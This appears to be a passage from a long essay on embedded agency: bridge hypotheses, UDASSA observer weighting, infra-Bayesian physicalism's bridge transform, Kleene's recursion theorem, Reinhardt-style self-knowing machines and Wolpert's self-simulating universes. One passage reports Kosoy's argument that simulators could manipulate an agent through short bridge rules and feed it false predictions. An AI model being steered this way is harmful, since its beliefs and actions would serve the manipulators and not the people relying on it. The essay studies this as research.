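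In these cases f fails even though it emerged as promised. As with the anvil, no data from before the damage can show which version will hold afterwards. A designer who wrote a single bridge into the agent as an axiom would make this worse, because the agent could never correct it. New kinds of hardware are harder still, because no old reading rule has a format for new kinds of experience. Bensinger's *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* mentions an agent that extends its visual cortex onto new hardware and gets experiences of a kind it has never had.

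### Finding the data without finding the thinker

A reading rule can recover the sensory data perfectly and still leave out the agent. For the parity robot, f may read only the wire that carries the light signal, and not the circuit that flips the bit. That is enough for a passive predictor, but an agent also has to act.

AIXI's programs take the agent's actions as input. A program that says "run the world, then read off these bits" therefore needs a rule for writing actions in, such as "set the motor wire to this voltage". Inside the program, this rule overrides whatever the robot's own circuit would have sent, so the circuit that actually chooses the actions appears in the model as a component whose output has no effect. One commenter on *Building Phenomenological Bridges* applies this to a laptop, where the parts that relay actions and rewards look vital but the processor's inner workings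 look like useless hardware. A careful agent would want to remove that hardware because it draws power from the same supply and might short-circuit.

More sensory data wouldn't fully fix this error, which comes from how the program receives actions. Bensinger also wants bridges that link the agent's beliefs, goals and decisions to physical parts. If Cai's hypotheses made its actions depend on its sensor, Cai could work out that a broken sensor would lead it to act badly, and protect the sensor even if no programmer had listed that danger.

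Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed, starts from the computation instead. As a reader explains it, the agent has its own source code and a set of possible world-programs. It tries to prove statements of the form "if my program maps inputs to outputs in this way, the world-program does that". To prove one, it may have to find events in the world-program that depend on each other as its inputs and outputs do, and in doing so it finds its own transistors. It can also find several copies of itself. But the agent's goals must refer to the world-program directly. Someone who wants paperclips would have to say what a paperclip is at the lowest level of physics, which nobody knows. In 2014 Bensinger said he didn't understand the theory well enough to judge whether it solved his problem. The bridge transform also starts from programs.

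### Weighing observers by their addresses

None of this settles how an agent should divide its confidence among several places that would all give it the same data. Bensinger counted knowledge of one's own location as an unsolved problem. One proposal, due to Hal Finney and Wei Dai, applies the universal distribution to observers themselves. Its usual name is UDASSA, short for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption". The self-selection assumption is that I should reason as if I were a random draw from all observers at all moments, and the universal distribution supplies the chances:

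m(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), over every program p that outputs x

Here the output x is a complete description of an observer's state at one moment, including its memories, and not just a stream of sensory readings. A typical program in the sum simulates a world and then locates x in it.

If a world takes 500 bits to describe, and locating two observers in it takes 80 bits for one and 90 for the other, the 500 bits cancel. The odds are then 2^10 to 1, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of being the observer with the shorter address. This weighting also works in a world with infinitely many observers. They can't all have equal chances, because the total would be either zero or infinite, but weights that shrink as the address gets longer can add up to a finite total.

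However, an address can be short for reasons that have nothing to do with the observer. A robot on patch 1,048,576 of the corridor gets extra weight because that number is 2^20, which takes fewer bits to describe than most neighbouring numbers. If the parity robot has a second capacitor wired in parallel, the same bit can be read in two places, so the robot may count for about twice as much as one with a single capacitor.

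A comment on *Building Phenomenological Bridges* describes a harder case, in which someone copies an agent only if it wins a lottery. Suppose a robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning, and an engineer turns a winner into 1,000 identical robots. Before it sees the result, how confident should the robot be that it has won? If each copy's address is as short as a single losing robot's would be, the copies offset the low odds and the answer is about 50%. But the shortest address might specify the engineer's workshop and then pick out a copy by number. The number adds about 10 bits to each copy's address, so the copies together weigh about as much as one robot, and the answer is about 0.1%. UDASSA gives a definite answer only once we know which kind of address is shorter.

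That depends on the universal machine. Suppose again that one robot takes 80 bits to locate and a second takes 90. On a different universal machine, with the second robot's position built in, the second might take 5 bits and the first 81. The odds then change from 1,024 to 1 in favor of the first robot to 2^76 to 1 in favor of the second. Advocates usually choose a machine that resembles an ordinary programming language, but familiarity to human programmers is a weak reason for an agent to expect to be in one place rather than another.

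Enough data can outweigh the choice of machine for a predictor that only watches, but not for an agent working out its own location. Suppose the two robots are in identical states, and the next lamp will be on for one and off for the other. Each will soon learn which robot it is. But one will see light and the other darkness whatever odds they started with, so neither observation shows which machine gave the right odds.

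## Can a theory say which programs the universe is running?

Weighing observers by their addresses gave different odds for different universal machines. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published in 2021, uses no addresses. Its agent knows its own source code, though whether a machine can know this is a separate problem. The agent considers descriptions of the whole world that don't mention its point of view. For each one, it checks whether the described world runs its code, and on what inputs. The agent should expect to perceive those inputs in that world, so it needs no separate bridge hypothesis.

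A theory needs a general rule for deciding which programs a described world runs. Kosoy put the rule in plain words in *14*, an episode of Daniel Filan's podcast, saying that the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different.

### Uncertainty without odds

An infra-Bayesian agent represents its uncertainty with a set of probability distributions, whereas an ordinary Bayesian agent uses only one. It has no opinion about which distribution in the set is right, a condition economists call Knightian uncertainty. It judges each action by its worst expected result across the set.

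Suppose the parity robot thinks the chance of light on the next patch is between 20% and 60%. Rolling forward gives it a loss of 1 if the patch is dark and 0 if it is lit, while staying put gives it a loss of 0.5. The expected loss from rolling is between 0.4 and 0.8, and the robot stays because the worst case, 0.8, is greater than 0.5.

Kosoy argues that averaging the set into a single distribution can stop an agent from learning things it could otherwise learn. Suppose an agent sees one bit a day. The bits on even days follow a rule it could learn, and it knows nothing about those on odd days. If it treats the odd bits as fair coin tosses and they are really 1 only a third of the time, its errors about the odd days can stop it from ever learning the rule for the even days. A set that allows any behaviour on odd days avoids this. Sets also suit an embedded agent, which can't hold a full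 description of a world larger than itself but can hold a set that includes the truth.

### Two programs and a screen

A hypothesis in this theory covers both mathematics and physics. Γ is the set of possible results of computations, and Φ is the set of possible physical states. For two programs that each output one bit,

Γ = {00, 01, 10, 11}

where 10 means that program one outputs 1 and program two outputs 0. Only one member of Γ is correct, but the agent may not know which. Let the physical world be a single screen that shows 0 or 1, so Φ = {0, 1}.

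A hypothesis Θ is a set of distributions over pairs (y, x), with y from Γ and x from Φ. Suppose that the screen shows whatever program one outputs, and that the agent has no idea what either program outputs. Then Θ consists of all distributions over the pairs (00, 0), (01, 0), (10, 1) and (11, 1). The probabilities in a distribution can add up to less than 1, and if Θ contains a distribution, it must also contain every smaller one. Possibilities can then be removed without rescaling the probabilities of the rest.

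The next ingredient is α, a subset of Γ that contains every result the physical world leaves open. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) illustrates this with 7 × 9. If every member of α gives the answer 63, the world runs that computation. If the members disagree, nothing in the physical world can depend on the answer, so nobody has worked it out, entered it into a working calculator, or arranged 63 objects in a seven-by-nine grid.

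The bridge transform takes Θ and returns a set of distributions over triples (y, α, x), where α adds the physically present facts to each pair (y, x). A distribution ω belongs to this set if it passes two tests.

1. ω gives probability only to triples in which y is a member of α.
2. For every function s from Γ to Γ, pr(χ(s∗ω)) belongs to Θ.

The first test requires the true results to be among those that the world leaves open. In the second, s∗ replaces y with s(y) in every triple, χ removes the triples in which the new y isn't in α, and pr drops α, leaving a distribution over pairs. So the second test lets us change the results of computations as we like, provided we stay within α. If α is what the physical world leaves open, Θ must still allow every pair we get this way.

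Now let the screen show 1 and try several candidates for α.

| α | What it would mean | Result |
|---|---|---|
| {10, 11} | the world runs program one and not program two | passes |
| {10} | it runs both, with outputs 1 and 0 | passes |
| {11} | it runs both, with outputs 1 and 1 | passes |
| {01, 11} | it runs program two and not program one | fails |
| {00, 01, 10, 11} | it runs neither | fails |

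The last row fails because s can send every y to 00. Since 00 is in α, the triple survives and leaves the pair (00, 1), which Θ rules out because the screen shows 1 although program one outputs 0. With α = {10, 11}, only the pairs (10, 1) and (11, 1) survive, and Θ allows both.

The largest set that passes is {10, 11}, which is also the natural answer. Because {10} and {11} pass too, the definition is less conclusive than intuition. It implies that the world certainly runs program one but leaves open whether it runs program two.

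A fact present in the world can be about several programs together. If the screen showed 1 exactly when the two outputs differ, the largest set to pass would be {01, 10}. The world would then contain the fact that the outputs differ without containing either output.

The rule also tolerates noise. Suppose the screen shows program one's output correctly nine times in ten. This is equivalent to showing a coin toss 20% of the time and the true output otherwise, so the theory gives a probability of at least 80% that the world runs program one. Kosoy told Filan that the overlap between the two physical possibilities determines this probability. With one error in 10,000, it would be at least 99.98%. The rule therefore handles noise better than exact Bayesian interpretations, which became trivial for the parity robot's bit if there was any error at all.

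### Why the agent must not know the answer

Suppose the agent has proved that program two outputs 1. Its hypothesis then allows only the pairs (01, 0) and (11, 1). When the screen shows 1, the only non-empty set that passes is {11}, so both programs count as running, even though the screen is still connected only to program one and the rest of the physics is unchanged. Kosoy gives the example of 2 + 2, which the universe always counts as running.

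Ordinary probabilities have much the same effect. Suppose the agent gives each of the four pairs a probability of exactly 1/4, and α = {10, 11} whenever the screen shows 1. The function that sends every y to 10 would then put a probability of 1/2 on the pair (10, 1), twice what the hypothesis allows. If α is instead {10} for one of the pairs where the screen shows 1 and {11} for the other, the same function leaves only 1/4 on (10, 1), because χ discards the other triple. Only sets with a single member stay within the hypothesis's limits and keep the total probability at 1, so every program counts as running. A Knightian hypothesis gives the pairs no fixed probabilities to exceed.

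This seems to make the answer depend on which agent is asking. Two agents could look at the same screen and disagree about program two because only one has done the proof. Kosoy and Appel suggest that the facts may still be objective, since an agent that has learned something is part of the universe, and its knowledge is physically recorded there. A second agent that knows the first is rational should agree that the fact is present. Kosoy and Appel offer this as a direction for research, and it doesn't obviously help when the two agents know nothing about each other.

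### What the rule makes of rocks and logbooks

Putnam could make a rock match any automaton by choosing labels for its states, but the bridge transform doesn't use labels. Suppose someone calls the rock's last state "1" because the parity program outputs 1 on the readings 1, 0, 1, 1. On any ordinary hypothesis about rocks, the rock would have ended in the same state if the program's output had been 0, so the rock is no evidence that the world runs the program. A proposed law linking the rock's temperature to the program's output would be a claim about physics, so it would make the hypothesis more complex and would have to fit the evidence.

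The logbook fails too, although it passed several earlier tests. Its record reads 1011 because of the lamp, and would read the same whatever the parity program computed from those readings. The wheel, by contrast, turns on the fifth tick only if the parity is 1. However, we can't conclude from the original theory that the rock and the logbook do *not* run the program, for the same reason that program two remained undecided.

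The theory is much more permissive than the mapping account in one respect. A grid of 63 pebbles counts as running 7 × 9, although the pebbles go through no steps. Or suppose program one is the parity robot's running-bit program and program two recounts all the robot's readings. If an agent has proved that the two always agree, only the joint outputs 00 and 11 remain in its hypothesis. When the screen shows 1, only {11} remains, so the world counts as running both programs, even if the machine behind the screen never recounted anything. The transform detects which results are present in the world, but an implementation claim also has to specify how the system reached them.

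### An agent that looks for its own code

The agent applies the same test to itself. Its source code G takes a history of observations and actions and returns the next action. In an example from Filan's interview, an agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent first supposes that G, given the red room as input, would return "raise the left hand", and then supposes that G would return "raise the right hand". If the physical world differs between the two cases, then according to the hypothesis the universe is running G on that input, so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see the red room.

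This changes which hypotheses the agent finds plausible. Kosoy's main example is a towel thrown over a camera. A dualist agent can describe this briefly as "every pixel is black", so a hypothesis that the laws of physics change at that moment is only slightly longer than one that they don't. A physicalist hypothesis would have to describe the camera and the towel in terms of fundamental physics to specify the same exception, which would make the exception very long.

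Kosoy also argues that bridge rules leave an agent open to manipulation. Intelligent beings in a simpler universe might simulate the agent and write its sensory data somewhere easy to describe, such as the spins of a few particles. If this made the bridge rule 100 bits shorter than the one for a real camera, the agent would favour the simulation by 2^100 to 1, and the simulators could then feed it false predictions. The simulation loses this advantage if the agent doesn't need a bridge rule, but Kosoy and Appel still consider such attacks possible.

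A dualist agent also takes its own existence for granted, so if a theory explains how the agent evolved, the agent can't count that in the theory's favour. The physicalist agent can consider worlds that don't run G, but it can mostly ignore those worlds because its choices make no difference there.

The number of copies doesn't matter in this theory. The world either runs G on a given history or it doesn't (possibly with some probability). Under UDASSA, by contrast, a second capacitor wired in parallel could double the robot's weight. Kosoy defends ignoring the number of copies by arguing that it is hard to say when two copies become one. Two servers might stand in separate rooms, then side by side, and then be a single computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors.

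Copies with different inputs remain distinct. If one parity robot is under a lit lamp and another is in the dark, the universe runs G on both 1 and 0. The theory assigns no probabilities to which robot the agent is. Instead, the agent chooses a policy that covers both inputs, evaluating each policy by supposing that G follows it and working out the worst expected loss. This avoids the dependence on addresses, but someone who thinks there is a fact about which robot they are will feel that the theory doesn't answer their question.

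### More programs can never be worse

The agent's loss function, which measures how bad each outcome is, depends only on which computations the universe runs and their results. An agent that wants paperclips has to want the universe to run a simulation of some physics in which paperclips exist, and it doesn't care whether the simulation runs on a computer or directly in physical matter.

The loss function must also satisfy what Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle, which requires that the loss never goes up when the universe runs more programs. Suppose an agent assigns a loss of 10 if the universe runs program two, perhaps because program two simulates somebody suffering, and 0 if it doesn't. When the screen shows 1, the sets {10} and {11} both pass the bridge transform's tests, and both imply that program two is running. The agent plans for the worst case, and the original transform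 can never rule out that program two is running, so the loss is 10 whatever the agent does, and the agent's dislike of program two never affects a decision.

Kosoy keeps the smaller sets because any description of the world might be coarse. A closer look at the machine behind the screen might reveal a second screen that shows program two's output. The theory lets the agent learn about finer structure without contradicting its earlier beliefs, but as a result the agent can never be sure that a program isn't running.

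The consequences are strange. Kosoy describes an agent that can experience only a red room and a green room. It must rank experiencing neither as the worst outcome and experiencing both as the best, with each room on its own in between or tied. A selfish agent of this kind must therefore rank death as the worst outcome. On Kosoy and Appel's definition, its loss is also that of its best-off copy, so if one copy has a loss of 2 and another has a loss of 8, the agent's loss is 2. For agents with wider concerns, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything they care about, and adding a world unconnected to this one can never make things worse.

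People can easily imagine worlds they would consider worse than nothing. About a year after publication, Kosoy called this conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and said that every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically odd. She and Appel had listed several options. One is that people may not be perfect physicalists, since nothing in their evolution required it. This is plausible as psychology, but the theory then doesn't describe humans, the agents we know best. Another is that someone who prefers death to suffering may be giving some probability to an afterlife, so that death isn't quite the worst outcome for them. This seems strained, because people who are certain there is no afterlife can have the same preference.

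Kosoy and Appel argued that the principle might do little damage in practice. An AI system that had learned a user's preferences and adjusted them to fit the principle would choose wrongly between destroying everything and a future worse than destruction. But if those were the only options, something would already have gone badly wrong. They added that they could easily have overlooked other failures.

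### A version that can say no

In April 2025, Marcus Ogren published a revision that removes the monotonicity principle, and credited Kosoy with all the mathematics. Ogren calls the original definition the liberal bridge transform and introduces a conservative one. The conservative version starts with the distributions that pass the original tests and keeps only the maximal ones, roughly those in which α is as large as possible. It then adds the results of applying the second test's functions s to these, all mixtures of those results, and every smaller distribution.

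When the screen shows 1, {10} and {11} drop out because they are subsets of {10, 11}. We then get the answer we expected at the start, that the universe runs program one and doesn't run program two. An agent that dislikes program two can now act on that preference, because some choices may lead to worlds that definitely don't run it. Selfish agents can also have many kinds of preferences about their copies, instead of counting only the best-off one.

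Ogren also defines a consistent set of beliefs about which programs run, without reference to physical states. The set must pass the first test. It must also be closed under changes to the results of computations inside α, so an agent can't be confident that 7 × 9 = 63 unless the universe computes it somewhere. A reassuring theorem about these beliefs is that if the universe runs one program only when a second program outputs 0, it must also run the second, at least in part. Otherwise nothing in the physical world could make the first depend on the second's output.

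The revision has a drawback that Kosoy and Appel foresaw in 2021, when they considered keeping only the maximal cases and worried that this would interfere with learning. Ogren's counterexample has one program with two possible results, 1 and 2, and a physical world with only one state. Under the conservative transform, an agent that knows nothing about the result is confident that the world doesn't run the program. If the agent then learns that the result is 1, it concludes that the world does run it. Learning more has added a possibility that the agent had ruled out. This never happens under the liberal transform, because it allows for both answers from the start.

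The second screen causes the same trouble, because an agent whose Φ contains only the first screen concludes that the universe doesn't run program two, and has to withdraw this if it later adds the second screen to its description. So "the universe isn't running this program" means only that nothing at the current level of description depends on the program's result. Closer observation could overturn that conclusion, but it is still more useful than the original theory, which gives no verdict, since claiming that an agent runs on one machine and not another requires some way to rule out the other.

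Ogren considers the lack of a theory of learning the largest remaining gap. Nobody has proved how quickly such an agent would learn to perform nearly as well as one that knew the true hypothesis from the start. There is also no list of natural requirements that only one bridge transform can meet, so the choice between the liberal and conservative versions still depends on which drawbacks one would rather accept.

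### The computer around the code

In this theory, specifying an agent takes more than its source code, because the agent also has access to a computer, which Kosoy calls the envelope. Some of the agent's actions are commands to run a program, and some of its observations are the results. A relation C specifies which histories are consistent with which members of Γ. For example, if the agent asks to run program one and then observes a 1, only the members 10 and 11 are consistent with that history.

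Kosoy and Appel first used C to define which actions the agent should treat as its own choices. The agent can't learn anything unless it can trust its memory. It therefore takes responsibility for its action on a history only if two conditions hold. The universe must also have run its code at every earlier stage of that history, with the actions the code really produces, and the computer must have given true answers. As Kosoy explained to Filan, sleep doesn't break this continuity, because the observations resume where they stopped. A simulation that starts the code with invented memories does break it.

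Kosoy later argued that C is part of the agent's identity. The code's policy covers both its queries to its computer and its actions on the outside world, so in a sense it reflects the agent's conscious thoughts. The same output might turn a wheel under one C and start a primality test under another, so two different agents could have the same code. Bennett's objection that a program does nothing definite without an interpreter also applies here, and the theory uses C to answer part of it.

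To find an agent in the world, we therefore have to check that the universe runs the agent's code on some history, and that every member of α is consistent with that history under C. The second condition requires the universe to have really computed whatever the agent seems to have computed on its envelope. Suppose the agent asks whether 91 is prime, and a prankster types "no" without knowing the answer. This is correct, since 91 = 7 × 13, but if nothing in the world depends on the calculation, α also contains results on which 91 is prime. These contradict the history, so the second condition fails.

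Kosoy thinks the condition may still be too weak, because it doesn't require a causal link between the computation and the observation. If someone in another town happens to factor 91 that afternoon, the prankster's lucky guess meets the condition, because the result is present in the physical world.

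## Can a machine know which machine it is?

Infra-Bayesian physicalism starts from an agent that knows its own source code. An old worry is that no agent could know this, because a complete model of the agent would have to include the memory that holds the model, the copy of the model in that memory, and so on without end.

The worry is correct about configurations, because a memory can't hold a full record of its present contents plus anything else. For example, a 20-bit memory has 2^20 possible contents, but those contents together with one further bit have 2^21. But an agent's code is its table, which stays the same size however much the agent stores. The parity robot's table has only four rows, so a robot with a few dozen extra bits could store it. A smaller version of the difficulty remains, because a robot that uses the stored table needs extra rules for doing so, and the stored table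 doesn't include them. Adding those rules to the copy makes the program longer again.

### A program that prints its own text

The American logician Stephen Kleene published a theorem in 1938, now called the recursion theorem, that removes this difficulty. A one-line program in the language Python illustrates the idea:

`s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)`

The program has 31 characters and prints exactly those characters when run. Its first half stores a 16-character template under the name s. Its second half fills in the template with the template itself and prints the result. In the template, %r marks the place for a quoted copy of the inserted text, and %% prints as a single %. The program can print itself without containing a full copy of itself because it uses the template twice, once as the pattern and once as the text inserted into it.

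The theorem extends this from printing to any computation. Let f(p, x) be any computable procedure that takes the text of a program p and an input x. Then some program e does to every x what f does when it is given e's own text:

e(x) = f(e, x)

The proof uses the template trick. For any program p, let d(p) be the text of a program that takes x and runs p on the pair (p, x). Let q be the program that takes a pair (p, x) and computes f(d(p), x). Let e be d(q). Given x, the program e runs q on (q, x), which computes f(d(q), x) = f(e, x).

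The procedure f might count the characters in p, check p for errors or run it. So an agent can have a program that consults its own complete text, including the part that does the consulting, without a regress. The theorem doesn't show how an agent built in some other way would discover what its program is, or what it would learn from being told that the program is its own.

### Predicting one's own next move

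An agent with its own program can simulate itself, but step-by-step simulation always falls behind. Suppose it starts the simulation at step 50 and needs ten steps for each step it simulates. By step 1,050, it has simulated only its first 100 steps.

For some machines, there is a shortcut that predicts the output without running every step. If a machine prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, we know its millionth digit is 1 because a million is even. But no shortcut works for every program. If one did, the recursion theorem would let us write a program that obtains its own text, uses the shortcut to predict whether it will print 0 or 1, and prints the other, making the prediction wrong. If the program instead simulates itself in full, the simulated program also begins by simulating itself, and nothing is ever printed.

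A version with the parity robot needs no simulation. Suppose the robot must predict its wheel's next movement by chalking "turn" or "still" on the floor before each tick, and its wiring makes the wheel do the opposite. Whichever it writes will be wrong, however fast it computes. But the robot is easy for others to predict, since anyone who reads the chalk, predicts the opposite and doesn't tell the robot will be right every time. The robot could even store the correct prediction in a spare bit that doesn't affect the wheel, so it fails only where its prediction controls what the wheel does.

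Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, proves limits of this kind for observation, memory and control as well as prediction. He represents an agent by two functions of the whole history u of the universe. X(u) is the question that the agent considers, and Y(u) is its answer, 1 for yes and −1 for no. The agent can infer a quantity Γ if, for each value γ that Γ can take, there is a question x such that

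whenever X(u) = x, Y(u) = 1 exactly when Γ(u) = γ

Now let Γ be the opposite of the agent's own answer, −Y. To infer it, the agent would need a question to which it answers yes exactly when it answers no, which is impossible. Wolpert points out that such impossibility results hold even in a finite universe without chaos, and even for agents that can compute more than any Turing machine.

### From Gödel's theorem to Benacerraf's machine

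Knowing one's program also seems to conflict with the limits on what one can prove. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that for any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, there is an arithmetical statement the system can neither prove nor refute, and that the system can't prove its own consistency. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from this in 1961 that the mind is not a machine, because for any consistent machine, a person can see the truth of a statement that the machine can't prove.

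In *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, Benacerraf (1967) objected that the person needs to know the machine's program to construct this statement, and that the machine is consistent to see that the statement is true. He then rebuilt the argument to find what does follow. Suppose I can prove only truths. Then the set of all statements that follow from what I can prove is consistent, and I have just proved its consistency. Let W be a theorem-proving machine that meets three conditions.

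1. I can prove that W's theorems include basic arithmetic.
2. I can prove that all of W's theorems follow from things I can prove.
3. Everything that follows from what I can prove is a theorem of W.

By condition 2, I can prove that W is consistent, and condition 1 lets me express this as an arithmetical statement about W's program. By condition 3, W proves the statement too. W therefore proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent by Gödel's result, and I am inconsistent too by condition 2. This contradicts the starting point, so no machine meets all three conditions.

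Lucas would reject condition 3, which says that I am at most a machine. Benacerraf pointed out that the argument works equally well against the other two conditions. I may be a Turing machine, but if I am, I can't establish which one. This holds whether or not anybody tells me that W is my program, because none of the conditions requires that. They do require a name for W that reveals its program, so "whatever is running in my head" wouldn't produce the contradiction.

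Benacerraf also left open the possibility that I am an inconsistent machine. The premise that I can prove only truths, and can prove that about myself, seems the most doubtful part of the argument. According to Koellner's *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018), Gödel believed that the mind is not a machine, but claimed to have established only that either the mind can't be mechanised or there are mathematical truths it can't prove. He thought that a proof of the first alternative would have to wait for a solution to the paradoxes about concepts, such as truth, that apply to themselves.

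### Knowing the code or knowing that one is right

William Reinhardt turned the question into one about formal systems, in which "know" has explicit rules. *A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander, 2013) sets out the system, which adds a symbol K to the language of arithmetic. Kφ means that the agent knows φ, and K obeys four axioms.

1. The agent knows every logically valid statement.
2. If it knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ, it knows ψ.
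3. If it knows φ, then φ is true. This is called factivity.
4. If it knows φ, it knows that it knows φ.

The agent also knows these axioms and the standard axioms of arithmetic. To bring in machines, number them all and let W_e be the set of numbers that machine e lists if it runs forever. Reinhardt expressed "I am a Turing machine and I know which one" as

∃e K ∀x (Kφ(x) ↔ x ∈ W_e)

For some particular machine e, the agent knows that e lists exactly the numbers x for which the agent knows φ(x). An agent that knows its own code can construct such a machine for any φ by having e run that code and list x whenever the code outputs φ(x).

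Reinhardt proved that this can't hold for every φ. To see the contradiction, let φ(x) be "machine x never lists the number x", and take the corresponding e.

1. Putting e for x, the agent knows this: e lists e exactly when the agent knows that e never lists e.
2. Suppose e lists e. Then the agent knows that e never lists e, so by factivity e never lists e. The supposition contradicts itself, so e never lists e.
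3. The agent knows everything that step 2 relied on, including factivity. So it can draw the same conclusion, and it knows that e never lists e.
4. By step 1, e lists e, which contradicts step 2.

Two repairs are possible. One keeps the agent's knowledge of factivity and weakens its knowledge of its code, by exchanging the first two symbols in Reinhardt's formula:

K ∃e ∀x (Kφ(x) ↔ x ∈ W_e)

The agent now knows that some machine matches it, without knowing which. Reinhardt conjectured that this knowledge is consistent with all the axioms, and Timothy Carlson proved it in 2000. The agent can still carry out step 2 for its unknown e, so it knows that there is a true statement of the form "machine e never lists e" that it will never know, but it can't tell which statement that is. Carlson's proof needed difficult results about ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity. *The Rule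 of Global Necessitation* (2012) traces the difficulty to the requirement that Carlson's machines know their own truthfulness.

Alexander made the opposite repair. His machine knows its exact code and obeys factivity but doesn't know that it obeys factivity, which blocks step 3. For each number n, he defines a theory Σ(n) containing axioms 1, 2 and 4, arithmetic, the claim that machine n lists exactly what the agent knows, and the claim that the agent knows all of this. A program can list everything that follows from Σ(n), but its list usually differs from machine n's, which makes the theory's claim about the agent's code false. The recursion theorem supplies an n for which the two lists are the same. If we define the agent's knowledge as exactly what follows from that Σ(n), the claim about its code is true. Alexander checks that the rest of the theory is also true, so everything the agent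 knows is true.

| | Knows its exact code | Knows that it has some code | Knows that all it knows is true | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinhardt | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Carlson | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Alexander | yes | yes | no | yes |

Alexander's machine can't know that it is truthful, but another machine can know this about it. Alexander reports a result about a family of machines, ranked so that no descending chain goes on forever. Each can know the exact codes of all the machines, including its own, and that every machine ranked below it is truthful.

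These results also limit what anyone can conclude from Gödel's theorems. Koellner describes a system with rules for proof, knowledge and truth in which Gödel's disjunction is provable. Reinhardt's and Carlson's work shows that the same system contains no proof that the mind can't be mechanised. Koellner thinks the system's axioms cover everything Lucas and his allies assumed, so reviving their argument would require a new assumption.

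### Arithmetical knowers and physical agents

The agents in these theorems are unlike any physical agent because, by axioms 1 and 2, they know every logical consequence of what they know. This is absurd for real agents. In Wolpert's example, anyone told the product of two huge primes would automatically know the primes. Koellner says he is considering the mathematical outputs of an idealised mind, not the performance of actual ones.

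The theorems are also only about outputs. Any machine that lists the right statements counts as the agent's "code", so an agent that knew its code in this sense might still not know whether it keeps a running bit or recounts its old readings. Reinhardt's result is in one way stronger than it looks for an implementation claim, because his agent can't identify even one program with the right outputs. But the result could only matter to an agent that proves theorems about arithmetic without end, whereas the parity robot proves none and a person proves only finitely many.

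Physical agents also have false beliefs, so factivity fails for them. If we let K stand for belief and drop axiom 3, a similar contradiction still arises within the agent's beliefs. Suppose the agent believes that its code is a certain program and that whatever it believes is true. It can still reason through step 3, so it believes that e never lists e. By axiom 4 it believes that it believes this, and by step 1 it must then believe that e does list e. Its beliefs are inconsistent, even if it was right about its code.

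A fallible agent can easily adopt Alexander's solution, which only requires it to stop believing that all its beliefs are true. Any agent that has ever been wrong has good reason to do that anyway. The agent also doesn't have to prove anything about its program. Someone could read their program off a manual or a brain scan, be 99% sure of it, and be 99% sure that their reasoning is consistent. Benacerraf's argument wouldn't apply to them, because it concerns what they can prove. So the theorems don't seem to be a serious obstacle to a physical agent learning which machine it runs on. The decoding problems that made implementation hard to establish from outside are likely to be a much bigger obstacle.

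### A world that simulates itself

An agent that has found its program might still not know where the program is running. Under the simulation hypothesis, we are part of a program on somebody's computer. In *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, Wolpert (2024) uses the recursion theorem to explore whether that computer could be our own.

Wolpert divides a universe into a computer, whose memory can grow without limit, and a finite environment that includes everyone outside the computer. Time moves in steps, and the laws are deterministic. If the environment starts in state w and the computer in state n, the whole universe at time t is in state g(t, w, n). His two main assumptions are that a Turing machine can compute g and that the computer can run any Turing machine's program on data from the environment. He doesn't claim that our universe satisfies either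 assumption.

Choose a time t. By the recursion theorem there is a program n* such that, for every w,

n*(w) = g(t, w, n*)

If people load n* into the computer and let it read the state of its surroundings, it eventually halts with a description of the whole universe at time t, including the computer itself as it was while running n*. There is a general procedure for finding n*.

If the environment has more than one possible state, the computer always finishes after time t. If it finished by then, its memory at time t would have to describe both the environment and itself, which would take more space than the memory has.

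Wolpert gives an example that makes the theorem look less mysterious. The computer copies the starting state of its surroundings, cuts itself off from them, and only counts until time t. Its memory then contains little besides the copy and the count, so it is easy to describe. The computer works out what has happened outside and adds that to the description. Wolpert concedes that one might call this cheating, and he also describes a program that never waits and produces one past state of the universe after another.

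*Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) argued that no computer, however powerful, can simulate its universe from within, because the simulation would have to contain a simulation of itself, and so on without end. Wolpert's delay avoids this regress in his universes, but only because the computer's memory can grow. If the memory is fixed, the earlier conclusion seems right, since the computer has fewer possible states than the universe it would have to simulate.

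Others reject the assumption that g is computable. *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) argues that physics contains truths no algorithm can establish, and that our universe therefore can't be a simulation. This conclusion doesn't seem to follow. Any laptop can run Conway's Game of Life one step at a time, even though no program can answer every question about what will eventually happen in it.

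Suppose we live in a universe that runs n*, and that the computer works through our history instead of calculating only the final state. There would be two of each of us, one outside the computer and one inside. Wolpert argues that no one could find out by experiment which they were. The result of any experiment is part of the universe's state, and the simulation reproduces that state exactly, so both copies get the same result. They also couldn't diverge afterwards, as a person and an ordinary clone would. The copy inside runs later than the one outside, but it can't detect the delay because every clock it can see is delayed by the same amount.

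Wolpert adds that the two copies would be equally real, and in a revision of March 2026 he calls it meaningless to ask which is really us. This goes further than the mathematics, because his framework never distinguishes real universes from simulated ones. He also describes an endless nest of copies, since the simulated people are running a simulation too. After any finite time, though, the nest would contain only finitely many copies. If the computer needs ten steps to simulate one, then after a million steps the first copy has reached step 100,000, the second step 10,000, and the sixth only step 1.

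The people in such a universe could know g and n* exactly. They would then know which program they were part of, and every copy would be part of the same program.

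## What would "I run on this machine" mean to the agent itself?

The people in Wolpert's self-simulating universe could write down the exact program they belong to, but it is less clear what one of them would be claiming by saying "I run on this machine", or what use the claim would be. "I" has to refer to the right speaker and "machine" to the right thing. There also has to be some way to gather evidence for the claim, and the claim ought to affect what the speaker does.

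### Can a hosted agent refer to its host?

In this thought experiment, the parity robot has enough memory to use words, and a universal machine in a laboratory has run the robot and its corridor since the first tick. The laboratory machine stores everything on magnetic tape. The robot learned the word "tape" from strips of paper in the simulated corridor.

In 1981 Putnam argued that someone in this position can't truly think that they are in it. His example was a brain in a vat that has always received its experiences from a computer. For the robot, the argument goes like this.

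1. A word refers to things with which the speaker has had the right causal contact, so the robot's "tape" refers to paper strips in the corridor.
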